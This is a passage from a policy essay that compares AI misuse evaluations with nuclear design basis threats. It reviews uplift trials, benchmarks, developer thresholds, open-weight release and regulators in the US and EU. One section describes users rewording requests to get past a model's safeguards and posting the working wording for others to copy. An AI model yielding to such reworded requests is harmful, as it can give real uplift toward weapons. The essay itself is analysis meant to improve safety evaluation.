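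The standard is strict enough that it could miss a real danger, because an attacker needs only one way of using a model that works. If a model greatly improved plans that people had already drafted but didn't help them start from nothing, Gupta and colleagues would not classify that as material uplift. They found that a model can even help with one of these tasks and hinder the other. Their corrections for multiple comparisons also reduce false alarms but miss some real effects, which could be the more serious mistake in this field.

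A profile also can't give a student every trait of an attacker. The student can work within a fictional budget of $7,500, but won't gain an extremist's persistence by reading about a character's motives for an afternoon.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

All four trials in the table compare AI with the internet, but a newer one makes a narrower comparison between two AI models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. No group had only the internet, and most participants scored zero.

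The comparison fits Reflection AI's purpose, which was to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already download. But the trial can't show how much either model helps a novice. When most people in both groups score zero, the test also can't distinguish between the models very well. Beam might have been no more helpful than Kimi K3, or the tasks might have been too hard for any difference to show.

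### Anthropic's thresholds and the people it tested

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the April 2026 trial that Anthropic listed under known biological weapons tested biologists with PhD-level training. These biologists had no expertise in bioweapons or biodefence, but they had years more training than the people the threshold describes.

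The participants wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure, and graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, but the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

If biologists with PhDs can't write a complete plan in 16 hours with the model's help, someone with a physics degree probably can't either. The trial is much weaker evidence about how much the model would improve the physicist's chances. It will also become less useful as models improve. Once some of the biologists succeed, we won't know from the trial whether someone with a basic background could have done the same, because the biologists' own training might have made the difference.

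The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, but both groups had only ten people, and Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

The mismatch mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic didn't use the trial to argue that protections were unnecessary. It said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, and applied protections anyway.

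For novel weapons, the same kind of participant was too weak to stand in for the attacker. In April, the threshold's example of an attacker was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. Anthropic asked ten PhD-level biologists to spend up to 16 hours each on a plan for a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. This result is weak evidence about a funded team, which could divide the work among specialists and spend months correcting its mistakes.

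Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts question the model and rate it. The median expert thought the model saved meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating, reserved for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. These ratings are more relevant to the threshold for novel weapons because the experts could judge what a skilled team might do with the answers. But the experts estimated uplift without running a comparison.

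By September, Anthropic had changed its mix of testers. When it tested Mythos 5.1, it included its own STEM Fellows, whom it counted as non-experts, for the first time. They tried to design a novel or enhanced agent, which is the task in the threshold for well-resourced teams, even though they were closer to the attacker in the other threshold.

A separate exercise tested whether a team with AI could do without a specialist. Five teams each paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in language models and used the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The two teams that had a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

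This is close to Anthropic's current threshold, which is whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. The result fits awkwardly with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't. Anthropic cites the model's weak ideas, poor judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise doesn't refute that conclusion, because it involved only five teams and a written plan, while the threshold covers the whole process up to use of the weapon. But the result suggests that specialists may add less to the planning than the threshold implies.

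The biology results in the September card don't include a trial with a control group. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is a reasonable way to save effort, though small capability gains could add up between trials.

### Tests without a human user

In many evaluations, nobody stands in for the attacker. The evaluator asks the model questions and counts the correct answers. Reflection AI asked Beam 200 questions on molecular biology, and Beam answered 48.5 per cent correctly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that the median expert biologist scores below 33 per cent. Reflection AI says a score like Beam's doesn't show whether a model could improve anyone's performance in a laboratory.

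The laboratory trial supports that caution. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about practical problems in their own specialities. Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement in completing the main tasks among participants who had access to o3.

One reason may be that these tests represent an unusually skilled user. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know which question to ask, or recognise a wrong answer. A high score shows that someone who asks like an expert can get the knowledge, but the score alone doesn't show how many other people could.

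Developers could once point to low scores to argue that a model was too weak to help an attacker. According to METR, they can no longer do this with most biology benchmarks, because models now outperform experts on them.

The human user matters less when the model can carry out the task by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which can use software tools over many steps, on tasks that combine biology and programming. The leading models match or exceed human experts. On such tasks, a test without a user may come fairly close to measuring what an unskilled person could obtain, since that person has little to do except ask. Such a test still leaves out the physical work, and *ABC-Bench*'s average score excludes refused tasks, so it does not show whether the person could get past the model's safeguards.

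Some benchmark designers want evaluations to include human users. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether language models can operate specialised protein-design tools. It recommends measuring uplift separately for novices, skilled researchers without computational experience, and experts in the field who haven't used these tools. Unlike a single score, such a study could show which of these groups the model helps most.

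### Cyberattacks

Some cyber evaluations have used human stand-ins too. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of tests Meta applied to its Llama 3 models, included a human uplift study. Cyber evaluators also have a large record of real attackers using AI, which biologists mostly lack.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) based Google DeepMind's approach on more than 12,000 real cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. They derived seven typical attack patterns from these cases and, for each pattern, looked for the stages that AI was most likely to disrupt.

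A bottleneck analysis identifies the stage of an attack that slows the attacker most. Suppose a group needs 100 days to prepare an attack and spends 80 of them on one stage. A model that halves the time for everything else saves 10 days, while one that halves the slow stage saves 40. An evaluator who tested only the easier stages might report impressive results even though the model would give the group little help overall. The slow stage may depend on who is attacking, since an amateur might struggle with work that a professional finds routine.

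Basing an evaluation on recorded cases resembles the way a government bases a DBT on a threat assessment. It keeps the evaluation tied to what attackers do. However, the record contains only the cases that Google noticed, so it would omit a sophisticated group that concealed its use of AI and anyone who was waiting for a better model.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluators need to measure a model's abilities and also ask whether attackers would adopt it, what it would save them and how much harm would follow. They tested leading models as cybersecurity assistants and found that the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate because it would give attackers few practical advantages.

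That judgment is out of date, because by September 2026 OpenAI had classified its model Astra as able to do far more than assist. The argument about adoption has held up better. Criminals who already make money with cheap, simple methods may have little reason to switch, even to a very capable model. But adoption can change quickly once somebody packages a new method for others to use, so the fact that attackers aren't using a model yet is weak evidence that they won't later.

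Cyber tests have problems with realism too. According to *From Promise to Peril* (2025), most evaluations of AI in security take place in controlled environments that are much simpler than live networks. Even so, an evaluator can let a model attack a copy of a computer system from start to finish and see whether it succeeds, a kind of test that nobody can responsibly run with a biological weapon.

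### Attackers nobody can recruit

In weapons evaluations, a more realistic stand-in for the attacker makes a successful test more dangerous. When a team of specialists succeeds, the evaluator has helped to produce a workable plan, whereas a failed attempt by beginners leaves only a bad one.

Researchers leave out part of the attack or replace it with something harmless. Gupta and colleagues insist that evaluators never let anyone carry out the attack plans, so their experts could only estimate how likely each plan was to work. Hong and colleagues had participants do real laboratory work, but on separate tasks that imitated the dangerous process. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing before authorising the paper.

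Skilled teams are also harder to test in practice. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Its co-author writes in a METR post that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. The co-author recommends that researchers start piloting designs for such trials now, and that large trials be run about every six months to check the results of quicker benchmarks.

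Developers rely heavily on expert opinion, sometimes from very few people. Anthropic used two experts to assess Mythos Preview on chemical weapons. When it tested Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. The experts may have asked about different things or had different standards, but with so few of them it is hard to know which opinion to trust.

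A state weapons programme is even harder to represent in an evaluation, because no company can recruit one. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. These people are the best able to spot the model's mistakes and act on its good suggestions. Evaluators can study skilled teams more safely through exercises on harmless problems, such as the one on crop disease, but they then have to show that a team's success on the harmless problem predicts how well it could develop a weapon.

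## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

A search of the web and research preprints in late 2026 found no published proposal to use a DBT for AI misuse. It did not cover news articles, so it may have missed one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, treaties and regulation. DBTs do not appear among the lessons Hatz lists. The works on domestic regulation come closest to the subject, but their lessons mostly concern preventing accidents, overseeing companies, reporting incidents and deciding who pays for the damage.

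Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually point out how different the two are. Hatz answers that a comparison can still help, because it supplies precise concepts, shows which policies would fail for AI, and gives ambitious proposals a precedent. This is true, but it makes the comparison very hard to discredit, because AI regulators can either copy a nuclear policy or learn not to, depending on whether the similarities hold. Comparing misuse evaluations with design basis threats is only worthwhile if it tells evaluators something specific about how to describe attackers.

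### The nearest proposals

Engineers often estimate a system's total yearly risk, R, by listing every harmful event i, multiplying its expected frequency per year (f) by the damage it would do (c), and adding up the results:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that probabilistic risk analysis works poorly for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the ways they might fail and attackers adapt to the defences. It offers more than 100 strategies that do not need probabilities, drawn from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. In one, a manager or commander reduces uncertainty by imposing limits or assumptions on a unit. A design basis threat (DBT) does roughly this for a nuclear licensee, which can plan for the attacker the DBT specifies without estimating how likely an attack is.

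There is little evidence so far that the strategies work against attackers. Gutfraind and Bier cite a study that applied them to a language model's false statements, in which 15 per cent of the strategies looked highly promising and were new to the project. But that study did not involve an attacker who changes tactics after engineers fix a weakness.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggests that AI developers build shared knowledge bases of attackers' behaviour, like ATT&CK, a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE that security teams use to imitate attackers and find gaps in their defences. Such a catalogue would make tests more realistic, but it only describes what attackers do. A DBT also limits how strong an attacker the operator has to stop. Without that limit, a developer would still have to decide when it had tested enough.

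*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the form of a DBT. One of its illustrative rules would require developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from gaining unauthorised access to model weights, copying them or tampering with them. The rule specifies an attacker and an outcome and lets each company choose its methods. But it concerns people who break in, so it would not help an evaluator decide what to assume about a customer with an ordinary account. It would also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the size of the training run, rather than a threat assessment, would determine who had to plan for attacks by a state.

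### What a shared attacker description would add

Developers' results are hard to compare because each developer tests different people for different lengths of time. Suppose one company reports that its model raised the success rate of biology graduates from 10 to 20 per cent when they were given a week. Another reports a rise from 10 to 15 per cent among engineers given a day. The second model may be more dangerous, but nobody can tell from these figures. If both companies had tested people with the same background, for the same time and on the same tasks, a regulator could at least rank the models.

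A shared description of the attacker would not be enough to make companies' results comparable, since they would also have to agree on the tasks and the control group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same difficulty. It gives comparable facilities the same design basis threat, but each site's exercises use a different attack plan, so a pass at one plant is not equivalent to a pass at another.

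Outsiders have good reason to want more fixed standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers' discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. Developers also put off specifying details, which limits what anyone can assess before the risks materialise. The paper concludes that the current frameworks may work better for companies' own risk management than for external accountability. A shared definition of the attacker would remove some of the developers' discretion, although each company could still decide how to interpret a result.

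Competition is another argument for a common standard. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including the NRC's, and concluded that shared requirements can make companies more willing to invest in security because they trust that their competitors face the same demands. The same applies to testing. A developer that gives skilled participants several months is more likely to find a problem than one that gives students an afternoon, so it may have to delay its release. If every developer had to test against the same attacker, thorough testing would be less of a competitive disadvantage.

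But companies can satisfy a standard without becoming more secure. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under prescriptive rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. AI developers could tune their model safeguards to the requests that the official attacker makes in tests, much as nuclear plants once added guards before an announced exercise.

A written description also gives critics something to object to. The NRC's public rule lists the kinds of attack, so hundreds of people could see that aircraft were missing and complain. When an AI threshold has no time limit, readers can't tell whether the developer considered a two-year project and dismissed it or never thought about it. But critics can't usefully challenge assumptions that are kept secret, as the NRC does with the number of attackers. An AI company would create the same problem if it put its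 attacker's time and budget in an unpublished annex.

The case for using DBTs to divide responsibility is weaker than it looks, because a DBT limits what the operator owes without making anyone else responsible for the rest. The NRC's refusal to define the boundary between the operator's duties and the state's shows this. In principle, a DBT tells the operator when it has done enough and leaves stronger attackers to the state. Under a similar arrangement, an AI developer could know which users it had to plan for, and governments, laboratories and suppliers of materials could prepare for the others.

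### One guarded plant and millions of accounts

A nuclear DBT describes one attack on one site, and the guards succeed if they stop it. But a popular model may face thousands of attempts at misuse, and the developer may never learn that one succeeded.

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of serious misuse attempts, which would be an excellent record for a guard force. If 5,000 people each try once, we should expect about five to succeed, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A description of the attacker for misuse evaluation would therefore need to include how many people are likely to try, whereas the number in a DBT is the size of the force that attacks one site.

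The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. A hole in one plant's fence doesn't help someone attack another plant, but a user who finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards can post it online for others to copy. Very few people may get through before that happens, and nearly everyone can afterward, until the developer fixes the problem. However, the developer can repair a model on its own servers for all users at once, while a regulator has to improve plants one by one.

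Failure also has much milder consequences for people trying to misuse AI. Someone who fails to break into a nuclear plant will probably end up dead or in custody, but a user whose request a model refuses can rephrase it a minute later. The developer can close the account, but that is a fairly mild deterrent if the user can easily open another.

An AI model's many users make it easier to gather evidence about attackers. The NRC had only a few attacks on protected facilities to study when it chose the size of the attacking force in its design basis threat. A developer that runs its own model can see what people ask for and how they try to get around a refusal. It may miss the most careful users, but it could base its description of attackers on far more observed behaviour than a nuclear regulator ever has.

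### When the model changes the attacker

Attackers in a mock attack on a nuclear plant end about as capable as they began, but evaluators of AI misuse want to measure the change in what people can do.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the route to a harmful outcome to a ladder. Each person starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and the missing rungs are what still separate the person from the harm. CSIS concludes that evaluators need to ask how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, as well as whether the model can do a task.

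Suppose building a weapon requires ten abilities. A student has three of them, and a trained scientist has seven. A model supplies four that the student lacks, but the scientist already has three of those four. With the model's help, the student has seven abilities and the scientist has eight. The student can now do about as much as the scientist could before, while the scientist has gained little.

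Calling the student a "novice" is misleading after the test, because the student can now do damage similar to a scientist's with the model's help. A developer that planned only for the modest harm a novice could do alone would underestimate the threat, while one that planned only for scientists would overlook the much larger number of students who could now do similar damage. An attacker tier for misuse therefore has to describe people without the model, and the evaluator has to find out separately what they can do with it.

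Ranking attackers in tiers makes it look easier than it is for AI to move someone up a tier, because people can't always use an ability that a model offers them. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, beginners with AI did not complete the main tasks significantly more often than beginners without it.

Each release can also change what people can do before they use the next model. If everyone keeps access to the first model, the student in the next test starts with seven abilities. Nuclear regulators face a slower version of this problem when weapons or skills spread, though AI may now help nuclear attackers gain abilities faster too.

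### What nuclear and AI specialists concluded together

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers to discuss how advanced AI might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. These are the two harms that the NRC's DBTs cover.

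*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), which the Center published in December 2025, reports that the experts mostly expected AI to strengthen and speed up what attackers can already do rather than create new kinds of attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also describes AI as a possible "accelerant". Some experts doubted how much the newest models add, since other software can also process large amounts of data. These are expert judgments rather than test results, and the Forum calls its analysis preliminary.

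If the experts are right, AI could make nuclear facilities less secure without making the DBT wrong. The NRC's DBT already assumes a trained and well-informed attacker. AI might help more groups reach that level without helping any of them exceed it. An attack that matched the DBT would then be more likely, but the DBT would not show the increase because it does not include a probability.

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear sector have to share responsibility, but most of it will fall on the nuclear sector. Nuclear facilities vary widely and keep many details secret, and people use models in many different settings, so developers can't realistically block every kind of misuse. Some developers may not build adequate safeguards. Case Lackner and Kara still expect developers to keep their models from working out sensitive information that is not public.

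The Forum funded the workshops, and its industry benefits from this conclusion. The Center describes its paper as independent research, and the argument is sound regardless of who funded it. A guard can stop an attacker who used any model, while a developer's safeguards affect only people who use that developer's model.

However, the argument does not carry over well to the weapons that worry AI developers most. It depends on attackers having to enter a guarded place to reach nuclear material. The Forum says that the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security frameworks that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack. It suggests that testing the security of nuclear facilities may be more useful than testing AI models, because lack of material limits attackers more than lack of knowledge. A cyberattack may involve no physical material to guard. Developers therefore can't leave as much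 of the responsibility for these harms to others, and their misuse evaluations matter more.

The Vienna Center's paper also warns against a "static, checklist approach" to nuclear security, because AI is changing too quickly. This objection applies much more to lists of required fences and cameras than to DBTs, since a DBT lets an operator replace an outdated defence without waiting for a new rule. But the DBT's description of the attacker can also become outdated, and operators will keep designing defences around it until someone revises it.

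Neither publication mentions DBTs, although the Forum raises the problem DBTs are supposed to solve. It says that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design tests and set meaningful thresholds. One of its ideas for future work is to develop shared threat models with governments and civil society. These would describe the most plausible ways for attackers to use AI. They would resemble a DBT only if somebody also decided which attackers developers had to plan for and which they could leave to others.

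### How quickly a description goes out of date

The NRC took more than nineteen months to supplement its DBTs after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and other regulators have been slower. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade. Some facilities no longer considered the guidance relevant.

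AI developers release new models every few months. After a meeting of AI companies, governments and weapons experts at Asilomar, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* warned that the relevant models were developing much faster than the institutions responsible for preventing nuclear war and biological catastrophes. Hatz adds that the most useful nuclear analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

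This is a serious problem for some parts of an attacker description but hardly matters for others. A biology graduate's training, a lone extremist's savings and the time available in a weekend do not change much when a new AI model is released. A description of people without AI could therefore remain usable for years, while evaluators repeated the test with each new model.

The decision about which attackers to exclude would become outdated much faster in AI than in nuclear security. The IAEA tells governments to drop attackers who lack the ability to cause unacceptable consequences. With AI, a group that was too unskilled to consider last year may be dangerous this year, and evaluators will miss the change if they test only the groups still on the list. They would have to reconsider the excluded groups whenever models improved substantially, which is more often than any nuclear regulator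 has revised a DBT.

### Open-weight models

Even if a developer's safeguards worked perfectly, an attacker could wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. How much the safeguards achieve therefore depends partly on how long the attacker would have to wait.

Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after a closed one. Safeguards on the closed model could stop an attacker who has to act within a month. An attacker with a year could wait for the open-weight model and still have six months to use it. Most developers' thresholds don't specify how long the attacker has, so they don't distinguish between these two attackers.

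The delay may differ between fields. An open-weight model could match a closed one on general benchmarks but be worse at biology, particularly if its developer had removed dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum considers such filtering promising but says its effectiveness is still an open question. A delay of a few months can be valuable. Software companies could use it to fix flaws found with the closed model, although it would be much too short for most work on a new vaccine.

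The nuclear field has no good equivalent of releasing a model's weights, a point that Hatz attributes to research on controlling AI hardware. Thieves who steal plutonium have only what they took, but anyone can copy a published model any number of times, and there is no site left to guard. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that detecting misuse "has gone out the window" when people run capable models on their own hardware. That is largely true of detection by the developer, but the police or a company that sells laboratory materials might still notice signs of misuse.

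In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) proposes three conditions under which nuclear-style international governance suits AI: the AI poses a serious risk of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled. Training a leading model may meet these conditions. Using an open-weight model meets them much less well, because the model is free and the user needs only enough computing power to run it. For AI that is accessible but may be very dangerous, Vermeer suggests looking at the governance of genetic engineering instead.

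A DBT places duties on an operator, who can strengthen the defences if attackers prove stronger than expected. The developer of an open-weight model can do very little after publication, so a description of the attacker is mainly useful for deciding whether to publish. This simplifies the evaluation in one respect, because the evaluator can assume that users will remove the safeguards and doesn't have to estimate how persistently they would try to get around them. But the description has to remain adequate for as long as people use the model, including future users with better tools.

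### Borrowed safety terms

Even a careful comparison with nuclear practice could mislead people if AI developers adopted the vocabulary without the obligations. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that this has already happened with other terms from safety engineering. They say that AI developers and AI safety organisations use established terms in ways that suggest compliance with established standards while removing much of what made the methods rigorous. They call this "safety revisionism".

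The safety case is one of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples. It is traditionally a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers start with a limit on acceptable risk and use the safety case to show that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set the target for how robust the protections should be. A company that derives the target from its own argument could choose one that it already meets.

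They also object to the lack of numbers. Under one engineering standard, a protective system at the lowest of four levels may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. AI developers who claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" give no comparable figure and do not clearly define catastrophe.

Red-teaming is their other main example. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful answers, which the developer uses to improve its safeguards. A nuclear force-on-force exercise is much closer to the older cybersecurity meaning, because it tests whether the guards notice the attackers and stop them. A developer could run a large AI red-teaming exercise without learning whether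 its own staff would notice a real attacker.

The underlying question in these complaints is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both.

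The term "design basis threat" would be easy to misuse. A company could write a description of an attacker, test its model against that description, and announce that the model was secure against its design basis threat. Many people would assume that intelligence agencies had contributed to the description and that a regulator had approved the result, even if neither had happened.

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly address AI in weapons and other military systems, where an unreliable model could kill people. Their argument applies less directly to misuse, since a model can work reliably and still help a criminal. They accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations, but do not regard those evaluations as safety assessments in the engineering sense.

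Nuclear security has never had a precise, democratically agreed standard for deliberate attacks, so AI developers who lack one are not departing from nuclear practice. For accidents at nuclear power plants, Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about one death per 10,000 people a year. The NRC has published no such figure for attacks. The "high assurance" it requires has no stated probability, the number of attackers it assumes is secret, and public comments changed little in the 2007 rule. But the NRC is a public agency whose rules are binding and can be challenged in court, and a company's own framework lacks most of these checks.

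The UK's AI Security Institute has described a misuse safety case that would provide some of the missing numbers. A developer tests the parts of its safeguards separately, then combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. It enters that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the safeguards would discourage real-world misuse.

The calculation requires assumptions about the attackers. If safeguards add 30 days of work, someone with a free weekend will probably give up, but a team with a year may not. A developer could therefore make the same safeguards look strong or weak by changing how patient it assumes attackers are, unless someone else had set that assumption beforehand. Somebody also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West criticised another attempt at more rigorous safety arguments for leaving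 that decision to "AI advisors".

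## Who has the information and authority to set an attacker specification for AI?

The NRC can set a DBT because it receives intelligence about likely attackers, has the legal power to make licensees prepare for them, and can show cleared staff the details it keeps from the public. The institutions below, which test AI models or oversee developers, each have only part of this information and authority, and none has published a description of an attacker that developers must plan for.

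| Institution | What it knows about attackers | What it can require of AI developers | Attacker description |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Test results, and what companies and other agencies share | Nothing; companies agree to testing | Loose terms such as "novice" |
| US National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | Classified intelligence | Nothing under the order | None published |
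| UK AI Security Institute | Test results, and links to defence and police work | Nothing; companies agree to testing | None official |
| European Commission | Mainly what developers and national governments report | Documents, access to models and corrective measures, backed by fines | None; developers define their own risk tiers |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | Nothing; it works with developers as a partner | None published |

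### The American testing centre

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which in its draft guidelines asks developers to write threat profiles, has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department.

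CAISSI tests models before release under voluntary agreements that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISSI could not require a company to keep submitting them.

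In *After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Covino write that the centre has most of the government's technical expertise on frontier AI but lacks the legal authority and resources its mission needs. They want Congress to establish the centre in law and give it at least $84 million a year. Under their plan, it would still negotiate voluntary agreements with developers, so it would remain much weaker than the NRC.

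The federal government has come closest to naming an attacker in a 2023 executive order, which covered models that could make it substantially easier for "non-experts" to make or use weapons of mass destruction. NIST repeated this definition in its draft misuse guidelines. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies. "Non-experts" was also a very broad category that could include both a schoolchild and a chemical engineer who had never studied weapons.

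DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, uses a similar term. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's research lead said one aim was to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent.

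DualChem does not test novices, however. Experts chose the questions and Scale scored the models' answers, so the results measure what a model knows more directly than what a beginner could do with it. FedScoop also defines uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. By that definition, a model gives uplift even if it only repeats what the person could have found on the first page of a web search.

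In November 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announces a draft open for comment until 22 February. Two weeks earlier, it released a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, which sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge (Hamin, 2026, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). A shared vocabulary helps people describe an attacker consistently, but someone still has to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, and NIST's guidance would not bind developers.

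### The June 2026 framework

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, probably knows more about sophisticated hackers than any other institution in the table. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, several agencies develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

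The order therefore uses the NSA's knowledge to classify models rather than to describe attackers. The agency may well have particular attackers in mind when it sets the threshold. For instance, it could ask whether a model would let a criminal gang do what only a few governments can do now. But the order doesn't require it to specify an attacker, and two agencies could agree on a model's score but disagree about who would benefit from it.

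The order also covers only cybersecurity, as the law firm Cooley points out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). CAISI's agreements cover biology and chemistry, but the order does not assign anyone to set a threshold for those fields.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The nuclear industry also lobbied the NRC over its DBT. In both cases, outsiders can't tell how much the lobbying affected the outcome.

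Thirty days should be enough for many automated hacking tests but is too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. If the government extended the framework to biology without allowing more time, it would have to rely on quicker tests or on trials the developer had already run.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, however, participation is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

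This is plausible, especially because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. A nuclear licensee and its critics can read the public rule and challenge it in court. A developer that takes part because it fears retaliation may not know exactly what the government wants, and can stop cooperating if the pressure eases.

CAISSI, which has a role in the framework although the order does not name it, may soon move closer to the people making these decisions. The administration planned in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that one reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the government's AI testers better access to intelligence. It would also move some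 of them from an agency that routinely publishes drafts and asks for comments to an office that has so far published very little about the framework.

### Europe

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

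The Commission is short of intelligence about attackers. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission depends on what national governments choose to share. It can learn a good deal from developers, who must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, and independent scientists can alert it to dangers. But it can learn more from these sources about what models can do and what developers have noticed than about who is planning an attack.

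The Commission has not used its powers to set a common attacker specification either. The Act's preamble mentions that models may lower the barriers to developing weapons, but not for whom. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice define their own risk tiers, which don't have to specify an attacker. The Commission could still object that a developer's assessment had ignored an obvious kind of attacker. That would influence developers case by case, perhaps strongly, since fines for the largest companies could run to billions.

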